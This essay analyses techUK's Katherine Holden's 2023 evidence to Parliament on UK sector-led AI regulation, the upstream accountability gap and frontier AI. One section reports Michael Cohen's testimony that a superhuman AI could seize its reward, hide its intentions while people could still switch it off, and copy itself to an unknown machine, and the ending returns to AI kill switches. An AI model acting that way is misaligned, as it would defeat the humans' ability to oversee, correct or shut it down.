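# Katherine Holden and techUK on how the UK should regulate AI

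## Who Katherine Holden is and what the UK proposed in 2023

Katherine Holden is a technology policy specialist who ran the data analytics, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital identity work of techUK, the UK's largest technology trade association, from 2018 until 2025. In 2023 she gave evidence on AI to a committee in each House of Parliament. The UK was then deciding whether it needed an AI law or an AI regulator, while the European Union was well advanced with a single AI act. The government decided that it did not need either yet, and that existing regulators would each deal with AI within their own remit, an approach called sector-led regulation. techUK broadly supported this approach, and Holden explained to MPs and peers why, and on what conditions.

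### From patient data to AI policy

Holden trained as a biologist at the University of Nottingham, according to Smart Data Research UK's staff profile, *Katherine Holden*. Holden's first job was in science communication and public engagement at the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public funder of life science research. Holden then led policy at the Association of Medical Research Charities, arguing for the value of patient data to medical research and working on models of consent and opt-out, the terms on which patients let researchers use their records or refuse.

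Holden then worked in government, first in the Cabinet Office on moving public services online, and later in the Deputy Prime Minister's private office, handling the digital portfolio. According to techUK's biography of Holden, the Cabinet Office job was as a policy adviser at the Government Digital Service, then a unit of that department.

Holden joined techUK in May 2018. Both parliamentary transcripts from 2023 list Holden as head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, and by early 2025 Holden was associate director with the same portfolio. Holden appears to have left in the spring or early summer of 2025. techUK still listed Holden in February, but by July Mahlet Zimeta had taken over as head of AI, data and digital identity, according to *Dr Mahlet Zimeta*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Holden's new employer says Holden spent seven years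 at techUK, which would put the departure around May 2025.

Holden's new employer is Smart Data Research UK, a national programme that helps researchers use the data people generate when they shop, use social media or look up directions. The programme puts its funding at £60 million, from UK Research and Innovation, the public body that also contains Holden's first employer. Holden was on the staff by November 2025, when a post by Smart Data Research UK (2025) showed "our Katherine Holden" at an event in Westminster on evidence and policy. Her staff profile gives two job titles, "Head of Policy and Research" at the top and "Head of Strategy, Policy and Partnerships" in the text. The second is current, because it is also her title in the programme's staff list, *Hub team*.

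### techUK and its members

Holden told peers in October 2023 that techUK had around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, and that about two-thirds were small or medium-sized firms (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The proportion is similar in techUK's membership brochure (2026), which gives a total of over 1,100 members, including over 700 small or medium-sized firms.

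The big AI developers are in there too. techUK has named Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among its members, and when techUK (2024) announced its AI and data analytics leadership committee for 2024 to 2026, the names included government affairs staff from Microsoft and IBM and a business development director from Huawei. They sat beside people from much smaller companies, such as the founder of Sendient AI, and from a law firm and BSI Group, the UK's national standards body. (Both lists are later than the hearings, so they show the kind of membership Holden spoke for and not its exact composition in 2023.)

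techUK is a company limited by guarantee. It has no shareholders, and under its *Articles of Association* (2021), each member would owe £1 if the company were wound up with debts. The board sets members' annual fees. techUK also sells sponsorship packages, hires out meeting rooms and runs a software escrow service, which holds a supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if agreed conditions arise. Companies that provide digital products or services join as full members. Law firms, consultancies and others with an interest in the sector can join as non-voting affiliates.

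The smaller firms' influence is hard to judge from their numbers alone. Each full member has one vote at general meetings, whatever its size, so in principle the small firms could outvote the large ones. On the board, up to ten directors come from small and medium-sized companies, and full members elect them when nominations exceed vacancies. Up to 24 more are "selected" directors, whom a nominations committee proposes and the board approves. With every seat filled, those reserved for smaller firms make up less than a third of the 34, though a small company's director can also take a selected seat. A general meeting has to ratify every appointment, but twelve voting members are enough for a quorum.

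The board looks like a cross-section of the industry, with many large employers. techUK's *Our board* lists directors from Accenture, Adobe, BAE Systems, Samsung, SAP and Visa alongside the heads of small consultancies and health technology firms. The president is Sheila Flavell, chief operating officer of the IT services company FDM Group. The board meets quarterly, and full-time staff run techUK from day to day. Three of them matter for the AI debate, and techUK's *Our Team* gives their roles: Julian David, the chief executive, who formerly worked at IBM; Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, who has overall charge of policy; and Sue Daley, the director whose technology and innovation programmes include AI.

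Lobbying is a large part of what members pay for. For 2025, techUK reported 47 engagements with ministers, 283 meetings with civil servants and responses to more than 100 government consultations. Its policy positions start in working groups of member companies, which report to a member-led council for each programme, and techUK promises members positions "that will benefit the industry".

Holden spoke to Parliament as a trade association's representative rather than as an independent expert, and she was careful about the difference. In one answer to the peers, she followed "we would say" with "that is, our members believe", and she began another with "For me, and I think for our members". Her testimony is therefore good evidence of what the technology industry was prepared to support in public, but much weaker evidence of what she thought privately. It does not by itself show whether the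 industry was right.

Speaking for a thousand companies is also difficult because they do not all want the same thing. If a product built on an AI model harms someone, the firm that built the model and the firm that built the product would each rather the other carried the responsibility. Model developers are usually called "upstream", and the companies and public bodies that build on or use their models are called "downstream". techUK has members in both groups. Such an association can most easily agree on things that suit all its members, such as clear guidance and well-funded regulators. When its answers are vague, disagreement among members is one possible reason, though an outsider can rarely confirm it.

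### What the government proposed

The government published the policy Holden was asked about in two parts. The first was a July 2022 policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, which described AI by two characteristics instead of giving it a fixed legal definition. One was adaptiveness, meaning that a system learns from data, so even its makers may struggle to explain how it reaches a result. The other was autonomy, meaning that a system can act without a person directing each step. Regulators would work out the details for their own sectors. Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, told MPs that this "seemed about right", because any definition had to be flexible enough to stop companies from avoiding the rules by having a human rubber-stamp a machine's decisions.

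The 2022 paper also set out six principles for regulators to apply, and proposed only light coordination between the regulators. Companies and civil society groups replied that this was too little coordination. Dozens of regulators interpreting the same principles separately could easily contradict one another, or each assume that another was responsible for a given risk.

The second instalment was the white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, from the newly created Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. (A white paper is a statement of government policy, often a step before legislation.) It kept the two characteristics and the reliance on existing regulators, among them the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority. By merging the two principles on safety and security, it brought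 the six down to five:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible for them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
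- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in a market.
- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, and it should be clear who answers for it at each stage.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should, where appropriate, have a way to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

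The government chose not to put the principles into law, arguing that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and might soon be out of date. A company that ignored the fairness principle would break the law only if it also breached an existing requirement, such as the ban on discrimination in the Equality Act 2010 or the rules in data protection law. Regulators would apply the principles using the powers they already had.

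The government expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, after an initial period and when parliamentary time allowed. This would have been a fairly mild step. Regulators would have had to take the principles into account when making decisions, but the duty would have given them no new powers and placed no obligation on companies. The government said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

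To answer the complaint about coordination, the white paper added what Holden and others came to call the central function. The government proposed to do centrally, and at first from within its own departments, several jobs that no single regulator could do well:

- monitor how the framework was working and feed the results back into policy
- help regulators to apply the principles consistently
- assess AI risks across the whole economy, including those that fall between two remits
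- scan the horizon for new risks and opportunities
- support innovators, partly through "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision
- inform businesses and the public about AI
- keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules

That is a long list for a body that did not yet exist and had no settled budget. Much of the later argument about the white paper, including techUK's, was about whether the central function could do so much.

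The timetable had three stages. In the first six months, to the end of September 2023, the government would respond to its consultation (which closed on 21 June), issue the principles to regulators with some initial guidance, and publish a roadmap for setting up the central function. In the next six months, it would find partner organisations to deliver the first central tasks and encourage the main regulators to publish their own guidance for companies. After a year, it would deliver a working version of the whole central function, a draft register of AI risks across the economy, and a first evaluation report. It would then update the roadmap and consider whether an independent body should take over the central work. The government missed the first deadline and did not publish its consultation response until February 2024.

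### The two hearings

Holden made one of her two appearances before the white paper came out and the other after it. The Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence on 25 January 2023, two months before the white paper and about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so when Holden discussed the government's approach there, she was referring to the 2022 policy paper. The session was the first public one in the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI, and the chair, Greg Clark, opened it by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, on the first panel, and Holden on the second with Manish Patel, chief executive of the AI company Jiva.ai.

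The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, heard evidence from Holden on 17 October 2023 for its inquiry into large language models. These are the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, which developers train on vast amounts of text to process and produce language. The white paper was by then more than six months old, and the government was two weeks away from hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Holden appeared on a panel to go through the white paper in detail with Florian Ostmann, head of AI governance and regulatory innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Michael Birtwistle, associate director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that had been more critical of the government's plans. Lord Kamall, who opened the questioning,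 declared as an interest that he had once served on techUK's Brexit advisory panel. He then asked whether individual sector regulators could deal with large language models better than a single statutory AI regulator.

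## Why techUK preferred existing regulators, and on what conditions

Holden told Lord Kamall that techUK supported regulation at "the sector regulatory level", but that this would work only if the government funded and coordinated it properly. techUK's position had barely changed in the nine months since Holden spoke to MPs, although it now attached more conditions.

### The argument

Holden starts from the idea that the harm AI does depends on what people use it for. A rule aimed at the technology itself will probably be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Florian Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee that using an LLM to write poetry carries very different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment. Even Michael Birtwistle, the most critical of the three witnesses, saw "a lot of advantages" in regulating AI close to the point of use.

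Holden then argued that existing regulators understand those uses best. They know how companies in their sector apply AI, what tends to go wrong, and which rules already exist, so they can tell where one is missing. For example, Manish Patel told the Science and Technology Committee that a company with an AI diagnostic tool must already take it through clinical trials and satisfy the medicines regulator, the MHRA. A new AI regulator would have to learn all of this from scratch or keep consulting the MHRA.

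(Ostmann pointed out that the choice was not really between sector regulators and cross-sector ones. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both work across the whole economy already. The choice was between using existing bodies and setting up a new one.)

techUK also argued that existing regulators could act sooner, because they could use their existing powers without waiting for Parliament to pass an AI act. "That basically means we can start tomorrow," Holden told MPs. Regulators working from broad principles could also adjust their guidance as the technology changed, whereas an act with a fixed list of high-risk uses would need constant amendment.

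The claims about context and expertise are hard to dispute, at least in sectors that have a capable regulator. The claim about speed looks weaker now. The first batch of regulators' AI plans came out on 30 April 2024, fifteen months after Holden said this and thirteen months after the white paper. That was still faster than the EU, which took about three years to go from proposal to published act, but the plans placed no new obligations on companies.

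### What techUK wanted in return

Holden told peers that the UK had, "I think, more than 95" regulators, with very uneven knowledge of AI. techUK's members dealt mainly with four of the strongest: the ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Holden said some of the others had not even thought about what AI meant for their work. Not all of them needed deep expertise, but they all needed a basic understanding. That would take extra money, which techUK hoped to see in the November 2023 budget statement. Patel had made a similar point in January about the MHRA, which had the expertise but too few people. Patel suggested that it draw on the universities instead of growing to a staff of 1,000.

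Holden also wanted somebody to map the existing rules. She said the many pieces of guidance, regulation and standards overlapped but still left gaps, and small companies did not have the staff to interpret them. Stephen Metcalfe MP asked whether one department or regulator should then take charge of everything. Holden preferred "the mixed landscape", as long as nothing was left uncovered. She said a body such as the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, could bring the relevant regulators together, and one of them could lead on each application.

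By October, Holden was also asking for one shared definition of high-risk AI. If the FCA treated a credit-scoring model as high-risk and the ICO did not, a bank would not know how much testing to do. This condition fits a little awkwardly with the earlier argument that contexts differ too much for a general rule. A shared method would probably resolve the tension, with every regulator asking the same questions about the likelihood and severity of harm but reaching its own answers. Holden's later phrase, "a common framework for determining high-risk AI", suggests that techUK had something like this in mind.

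Much of this work would fall to the central function. The white paper had given it so many jobs that Holden wanted the government to pick the most urgent. For techUK, these were helping regulators apply the principles and agreeing the high-risk framework. Nearly every regulator already did some horizon scanning, which the central function could build on. The function would need auditors, lawyers, security specialists, ethicists and people with practical experience of deploying AI systems. Such people are scarce, so techUK was open to secondments and rotating seats.

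(Holden had left MPs with two further requests in January: an effective market in AI assurance, and rules compatible with those of other countries.)

### An independent body without an act of Parliament?

Holden's most ambitious condition was that the central function be independent, something the white paper had left for later. techUK's members wanted it to be free of ministers and the political cycle, and to report "almost directly to Parliament". A general election was coming, and companies wanted rules that would survive a change of minister.

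When Baroness Featherstone asked about the trade-off, Holden acknowledged that an independent body would cost more and that Parliament would have to find time to legislate for it. The need for legislation is awkward for techUK's overall argument, because the attraction of existing regulators was that nobody had to wait for it. The government could reconcile the two by starting with an internal unit and legislating for an independent body once the model has settled. But ministers who control a working unit have little reason to spend parliamentary time on giving it away, and Holden did not suggest anything that would make them do so.

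The other witnesses wanted independence too. Birtwistle saw few disadvantages to it, and Ostmann said that regulators had strongly favoured it when the Alan Turing Institute interviewed them. So the government was resisting, or at least postponing, something that industry, researchers and regulators all supported.

It never made the change. Birtwistle told the peers that officials were already setting up a central AI risk function inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In spring 2024 techUK was still waiting for news of the steering committee that was meant to guide the regulators. An election and a change of government followed that July. By July 2026 there was another new prime minister, the department no longer existed under its old name, and the minister for AI sat jointly in the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. Two months later the Joint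 Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". I think Holden's worry about the political cycle was justified.

### Live facial recognition as a test case

In January Holden repeatedly used the example of live facial recognition in policing. Cameras scan the faces of people in a public place, and software compares them with a list of people the police are looking for. It is a good test of sector-led regulation because several bodies have an interest in it but none covers all of it.

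Holden proposed a small working group, like an expanded version of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the ICO, CMA, FCA and Ofcom already coordinate. It would include the ICO, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, any other regulator with an interest and "probably the Home Office". The members would look for gaps in the rules and agree how to fill them. The Home Office would be an odd member, since it is the department responsible for the police and not a regulator. Holden did not name the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, although discrimination was what worried MPs most.

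Holden opposed a full ban, describing it as the usual position in Europe. A ban could stifle innovation and rule out good uses, such as finding missing children or identifying mental illness. The first example is weaker than it seems, because the EU's original proposal already exempted police searches for missing children.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told Holden "you sound quite excited about facial recognition", and said that she herself was sceptical and scared. She worried that the software would pick out the wrong person as a criminal, as happened to Randall Reid, a 28-year-old who spent almost a week in jail for a robbery he was nowhere near. She did not object to searching a crowd for someone whose picture the police already had. She asked whether regulation could remove bias and discrimination from the technology.

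Holden replied that bias is "just innately part of training data", though developers can reduce it. She said the legitimate uses were "very narrow and context-specific", and that cases like Reid's were unacceptable and might call for future regulation. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't address the hardest part, which is deciding how many wrongful identifications are tolerable, and for what purpose, if nobody can remove the bias completely. Michael Osborne, asked about the same sort of case earlier that morning, called it "a no-go area". Regulators can write guidance on accuracy and human checks, but Parliament would normally decide whether to ban the police from using a technology in a certain way.

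Parliament has not settled the issue of face scanning in public places without consent. The Joint Committee's 2026 report still lists it among the harms witnesses described. The committee wants to outlaw the "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data" and found no equivalent ban in current UK law, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

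### The comparison with the EU

Holden criticised the EU AI Act in both hearings, while it was still a draft. In January she said the EU had "a static list of high-risk applications", which would need updating "very, very regularly". By October, generative AI was a better example of the need for updates. According to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Holden described "a lot of scrambling around" and said the UK was "future-proofing" its approach.

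This is partly true, but "static" is too strong. The draft let the Commission add uses to the list without a new act, as long as they fell within eight broad areas. The scrambling also produced binding rules for general-purpose models, and the UK has no such rules.

Holden also warned MPs that the act would reach beyond the EU, covering any AI system whose output people used there, wherever the provider was based. Many techUK members sell in Europe, so Holden wanted some alignment between UK and EU rules. Butler saw "a bit of a contradiction" between this and the criticism of the EU. Holden answered that techUK was not "completely anti the EU's approach", and that it would take time to see whose approach was better. A few minutes earlier, Holden had told Rebecca Long Bailey MP that the UK and EU shared very similar ethical principles on transparency, explainability, safety and security.

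That mostly answers the charge, because two countries can have different laws and still accept the same test results and documentation. But it also reduces the advantage of the UK's approach. A company that sells in both markets has to meet the EU's requirements whatever the UK does, so lighter UK rules mainly help companies that do not sell in the EU.

The EU has since fallen behind its own timetable. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a package of simplifications and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images (press release, *AI Act*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for the listed high-risk uses moved back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk deadlines moved to August 2028. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI still took effect in August 2026. Legal scholar Vera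 Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels only bought itself time.

The delay gives some support to Holden's view that detailed legislation is slow and cumbersome. It gives less support to the prediction about the list, since all eight high-risk categories kept their obligations. The nudifier ban shows that the EU has to update its AI Act as new uses appear and is able to do so.

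### Gaps and budgets

Birtwistle accepted much of the theory behind sector-led regulation but thought it had "pretty high conditions for success", which the UK did not meet. Some areas had no regulator. Osborne had told MPs about a hiring algorithm at Amazon that favoured men over women with otherwise identical CVs. Equality and data protection law would apply to such a system in the UK, but Birtwistle pointed out that there was no recruitment or employment regulator to apply the white paper's principles. Benefits and tax administration had no regulator either. The mapping exercise Holden wanted would reveal these gaps, but regulators could not fill gaps outside their remits.

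Regulators' powers were also uneven. Holden said many regulators already had sufficient powers over LLMs. Birtwistle thought this was true of perhaps five or six, that dozens of others were far behind, and that very few had powers over the developers of the underlying models. The proposed duty to have due regard to the principles was "very minimalistic", and some regulators privately doubted it would change their decisions. Birtwistle suggested requiring regulators to report to Parliament against measurable objectives.

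The panel also discussed funding. Birtwistle compared AI with aviation, medicines, food and finance, where people trust the products partly because well-equipped regulators oversee them. Birtwistle said those regulators had budgets "in the region of tens of millions of pounds per year", and that the government should plan to fund AI regulation on the same scale, whether it used one regulator or many. When Baroness Featherstone asked the panel for a figure, Holden said that this "seems to be the ballpark".

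In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI capabilities. That averages about £105,000 for each of 95 regulators, perhaps enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. Many of the 95 have little to do with AI. If the money went only to those with AI-related remits, of which there are 13 or more according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the average would be at most about £770,000. Even at £20 million a year, the lowest sensible reading of "tens of millions", the whole fund would cover only six months.

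### How the model has fared

Twelve regulators published plans in April 2024, which techUK called a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver the coordination and skills that industry wanted. techUK thought the plans from the ICO, CMA, FCA and Ofcom were the most comprehensive, and that the ICO's showed the benefits of a flexible approach. Holden had already singled out these four regulators as advanced.

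The plans from the MHRA and EHRC, by contrast, showed "a desperate need for additional resources". The MHRA had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have 7.5 within a year. That is a poor result for the sector where the argument from expertise is strongest. techUK said the £10 million would help with individual projects but was "not an uplift in overall funding". Without more money, it argued, the government should at least help regulators pool experts and computing power. techUK still supported the model, but its criticisms were now close to Birtwistle's.

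The mapping exercise made some progress. In February 2024 the government promised to analyse gaps in regulators' powers. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the successor to the Commons committee that had questioned Holden, welcomed this in the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. The analysis was still unfinished that May, when the committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The report backed the sectoral approach, but said that the approach's success would depend on regulators' powers, coordination and resources, and that the next government should be ready to legislate if it proved insufficient. On the main points, this was close to what Holden had asked for.

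The Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less patient in September 2026. It found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that left people unable to get redress, and called for an AI bill and a new, independent statutory regulator. The regulator would monitor risks across the economy and could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the regulator needed "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Holden had also wanted an independent body, but one that would coordinate the existing regulators.

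The committee's proposals also partly meet Holden's objection to a fixed list. Rijo reports that the committee wants broad principles in the act, with the details in codes of practice that the authorities can update more quickly. Low-risk uses would face lighter requirements. Such an act could be fairly flexible, although companies would still have to wait for Parliament to pass it.

They may wait some time. The previous government promised legislation for the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, but no AI bill has followed. The official response to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and experts complain to the prime minister that the deadline passed without a response.

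## Large language models and frontier AI: did regulators need new powers?

The bill that ministers promised in 2024 concerned only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sector-led regulation is hardest to apply to these models because their developers do not belong to any one sector. In January 2023, the two Oxford researchers who gave evidence to MPs just before Holden described the most extreme version of the problem.

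### The exchange over AI takeover

Michael Cohen told the Science and Technology Committee that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any task, "could kill everyone". Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, much as people train a dog with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to obey, and a bear would probably take the treats by force. Cohen argued that a sufficiently capable AI would likewise seize control of its own reward, then use all the energy it could get to keep that control, leaving none for humans.

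Cohen thought this danger came from agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and did not expect it from systems that only make predictions or only imitate people. Cohen wanted national and international rules against those agent designs, which would apply while companies were still building a system. Cohen thought extensive tests of a finished system would do little to rule out a catastrophe.

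Several MPs were doubtful. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't "just pull the plug". Cohen replied that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still turn it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario". Aaron Bell compared the concern to the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen said that researchers had looked closely at both fears, and only the one about CERN had gone away.

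Michael Osborne thought the bleak scenario was realistic, and that AI could be as dangerous to humans as humans had been to the dodo. Osborne was especially worried about an arms race between countries and between companies, and said Google had publicly accepted more risk to compete with OpenAI. Osborne had some hope that governments could agree on rules, given the world's record on controlling nuclear weapons. Neither researcher would give a date for such a system, but Cohen saw a small chance of one within five years and said it might also take another 60.

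Metcalfe then asked Holden's panel how governments could prevent a dystopian future, though he said he did not necessarily believe in one. Holden answered that regulators needed enough capacity to govern AI, the ability to identify high-risk uses and a coherent approach. She gave the example of a working group on live facial recognition.

This doesn't really answer Cohen. A better-staffed ICO might catch more misuse of facial recognition, but Cohen was worried about how developers design and train their most advanced systems, and no UK regulator was responsible for overseeing that. Metcalfe's question was very broad, though, and he had more or less invited the witnesses to set the extreme scenario aside. Manish Patel came a little closer to addressing Cohen's concern by distinguishing simple predictive tools from AI that approaches human-like intelligence and needs "a more rigorous approach".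 But Patel wanted regulators to intervene once a product was "out in the wild", which could be too late if Cohen was right.

### Holden's case for a review first

By October 2023 LLMs were the main subject. Holden consulted techUK's members and then told the Communications and Digital Committee that many regulators already had sufficient powers. She cited the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as an example.

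The ICO had issued the notice earlier that month over Snap's chatbot, My AI. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final enforcement notice. This is decent evidence for Holden's claim, since a regulator used an existing law to change what a company did within about seven months. But My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, and the ICO's case was against Snap. So the example shows that a regulator could deal with a downstream company on one issue, privacy, and is little evidence of whether one could do the same with the developer of the underlying model.

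Holden accepted that regulators might need more powers, but wanted an in-depth review first, to avoid "a knee-jerk response". The review would work out which risks were new and whether existing rules dealt with them. Baroness Harding asked whether each regulator should carry out its own review, and Holden said it probably had to happen centrally. She said the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up that year to study advanced models, could do much of the research if it had more resources and worked with industry and civil society.

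That order is sensible, but Holden did not suggest a deadline. Michael Birtwistle pointed out that a technology is much harder to regulate once society depends on it, and that companies were already building LLMs into search engines and office software. Even if the government published a bill the next day, it might take years to come into force, and a long review would add to the delay.

Lord Griffiths asked whether people at the cutting edge had enough room to raise concerns. Holden wanted staff to have clear routes for escalating them within companies, within regulators and as part of the central function. She also called global standards "fundamental" and repeated a comparison she had heard with climate change, where one country's efforts achieve little if another undoes them. She singled out deepfakes and misinformation as a risk that was already present. With a general election coming,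 she thought "further measures probably need to be put in place", and she did not suggest waiting for the review before introducing them.

Holden also said she agreed "completely" with Florian Ostmann about the importance of registries, auditing, standards and assurance. Ostmann had just described a proposal to require any company that developed an LLM to register it in a central database and report on its capabilities and any incidents. Holden did not say whether registration should be compulsory. A compulsory register would almost certainly need new legislation, so her support for registries is in some tension with her view that existing powers were mostly sufficient.

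### The upstream gap

Birtwistle's main objection was that most regulators could not reach the companies that make the models. He and Ostmann described the problem in much the same way, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A small number of companies, mostly outside the UK, develop foundation models, and a huge number of other products depend on them.
2. Many of the risks in those products come from decisions the developers make, such as what data to train on.
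3. A sector regulator can usually act only against companies in its sector. The FCA can hold a bank responsible for its customer service chatbot, but the company that developed the underlying model is normally outside the FCA's remit.
4. The bank may be unable to check the model properly, because nothing obliges the developer to tell it how the model was made.
5. The ICO and CMA can investigate developers, but only on issues within their own remits, such as data protection or competition.

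Suppose a foundation model has picked up from its training data the prejudices that women exaggerate their pain and that men are better suited to senior jobs. One British company uses the model in a medical device that assesses symptoms, and another uses it to sort job applications.

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is one of the few regulators that can examine the whole supply chain, up to the model's developer. It can require the model to be non-discriminatory when used in medical devices. But Birtwistle explained that it cannot require the same change for the model's other users, so the developer could supply a corrected version for medical devices and leave the original on sale.

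The recruitment company would then still be using the original. No recruitment regulator would check its product. A rejected applicant could bring a claim under equality or data protection law, and the EHRC or the ICO could investigate. But the applicant would first have to suspect something was wrong, and the employer might not know enough about the model to explain what happened. Even a successful claim would not oblige the developer to fix the model for anyone else.

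Asked about this gap, Holden said the central function could take "a holistic perspective on the AI supply chain" and clarify where a problem lay and which regulator was responsible for it. She also wanted more AI assurance along the chain, to find the source of a problem quickly.

This would help a bit. The MHRA could report the first prejudice to the central function, which could warn the EHRC and the ICO to look out for others. But it assumes that every problem falls to some regulator, which Birtwistle denied. The central function had no powers of its own, so even if it identified the developer as the source of the problem, it couldn't make the developer do anything. Holden's answer may also reflect techUK's membership. A duty on developers to share information would help many of its downstream members but burden a few large upstream ones, whereas better coordination would not burden either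 group much.

There was still a case for regulating uses, because developers cannot foresee everything their customers will do. Birtwistle noted that customers can retrain a model in ways that make later risks harder for the developer to see. Ostmann suggested transparency or reporting requirements for developers as a minimum, which would have left the sector regulators in place. Birtwistle wanted the voluntary commitments expected at the Bletchley summit to become the basis of a legal framework.

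### What the Lords concluded

The House of Lords (2024) published the committee's report on LLMs in February, covering the trends it expected over the next three years. The peers were optimistic about the technology but thought voluntary commitments from a few companies were not enough. They called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, which went further than anything Holden had proposed.

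However, they were not persuaded by warnings like Cohen's, and considered fears about human extinction exaggerated. They thought the government had become too focused on what the technology law body SCL called "a narrow view of AI safety", and wanted more attention paid to opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. Holden's choice of deepfakes as the current risk fits this view.

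The committee agreed with Holden on much else. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, it called for faster resourcing of the central support teams and for accredited standards and common auditing methods. It was closer to Birtwistle on powers, and wanted some regulators to be able to investigate and impose sanctions. It also wanted a legal review of liability.

The peers also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they are meant to oversee. They did not accuse techUK of this, but the warning affects how much weight to give its evidence. Holden mentioned that techUK had held an event with the technology secretary on the morning of the hearing. Such events are normal for a trade association, and regulators need what companies know, but ministers also hear the industry's view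 often and in detail as a result. The secondments and advisory committees that Holden suggested for the central function would bring in scarce expertise, but could also bring the industry's view into government.

I would therefore put the least weight on claims by Holden that members stood to gain from and outsiders could not easily check. One is that "many regulators have sufficient powers", especially as it came from consulting the companies those powers would affect. I would give more weight to her support for registries, because some members would have to comply with them. But capture can also lead to stricter rules. Large developers may support expensive compulsory tests out of self-interest, because they can afford them more easily than their smaller rivals can.

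### From a promised bill to a refusal

The Conservative government conceded part of the upstream argument within four months of the October hearing. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it accepted that a context-based approach could miss risks from highly capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. It made a case for binding requirements on those developers, but said it would legislate only once it understood the risks better and if voluntary measures proved inadequate. This was close to the order of steps Holden had recommended.

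Doubts about the voluntary measures soon arose. The Frontier AI Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to test models before their release. According to Wired-Gov, the Commons committee said in May 2024 that it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models.

Labour's manifesto that June promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July committed ministers only to seek appropriate legislation. Such a bill need not have conflicted with techUK's support for sector-led regulation, since existing regulators could have kept responsibility for how people used AI. It would have bound very few of techUK's members, and might have helped many others by making developers more open. Holden's main argument against acting quickly, that nobody had yet reviewed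 the risks, also weakened as the institute did more research.

But the bill did not come, and the delay caused its own problems for businesses. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one peer complained that companies were left "in a state of flux" while having to prepare for possible heavy-handed measures (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Holden had told peers in 2023 that her members wanted certainty. In June, another peer said that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

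By the autumn, AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries, and the idea of shutting AI systems down had returned. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. They might well help with a system running in a British data centre, but would do much less about one running abroad, or one that had already copied itself elsewhere, as Cohen had warned.

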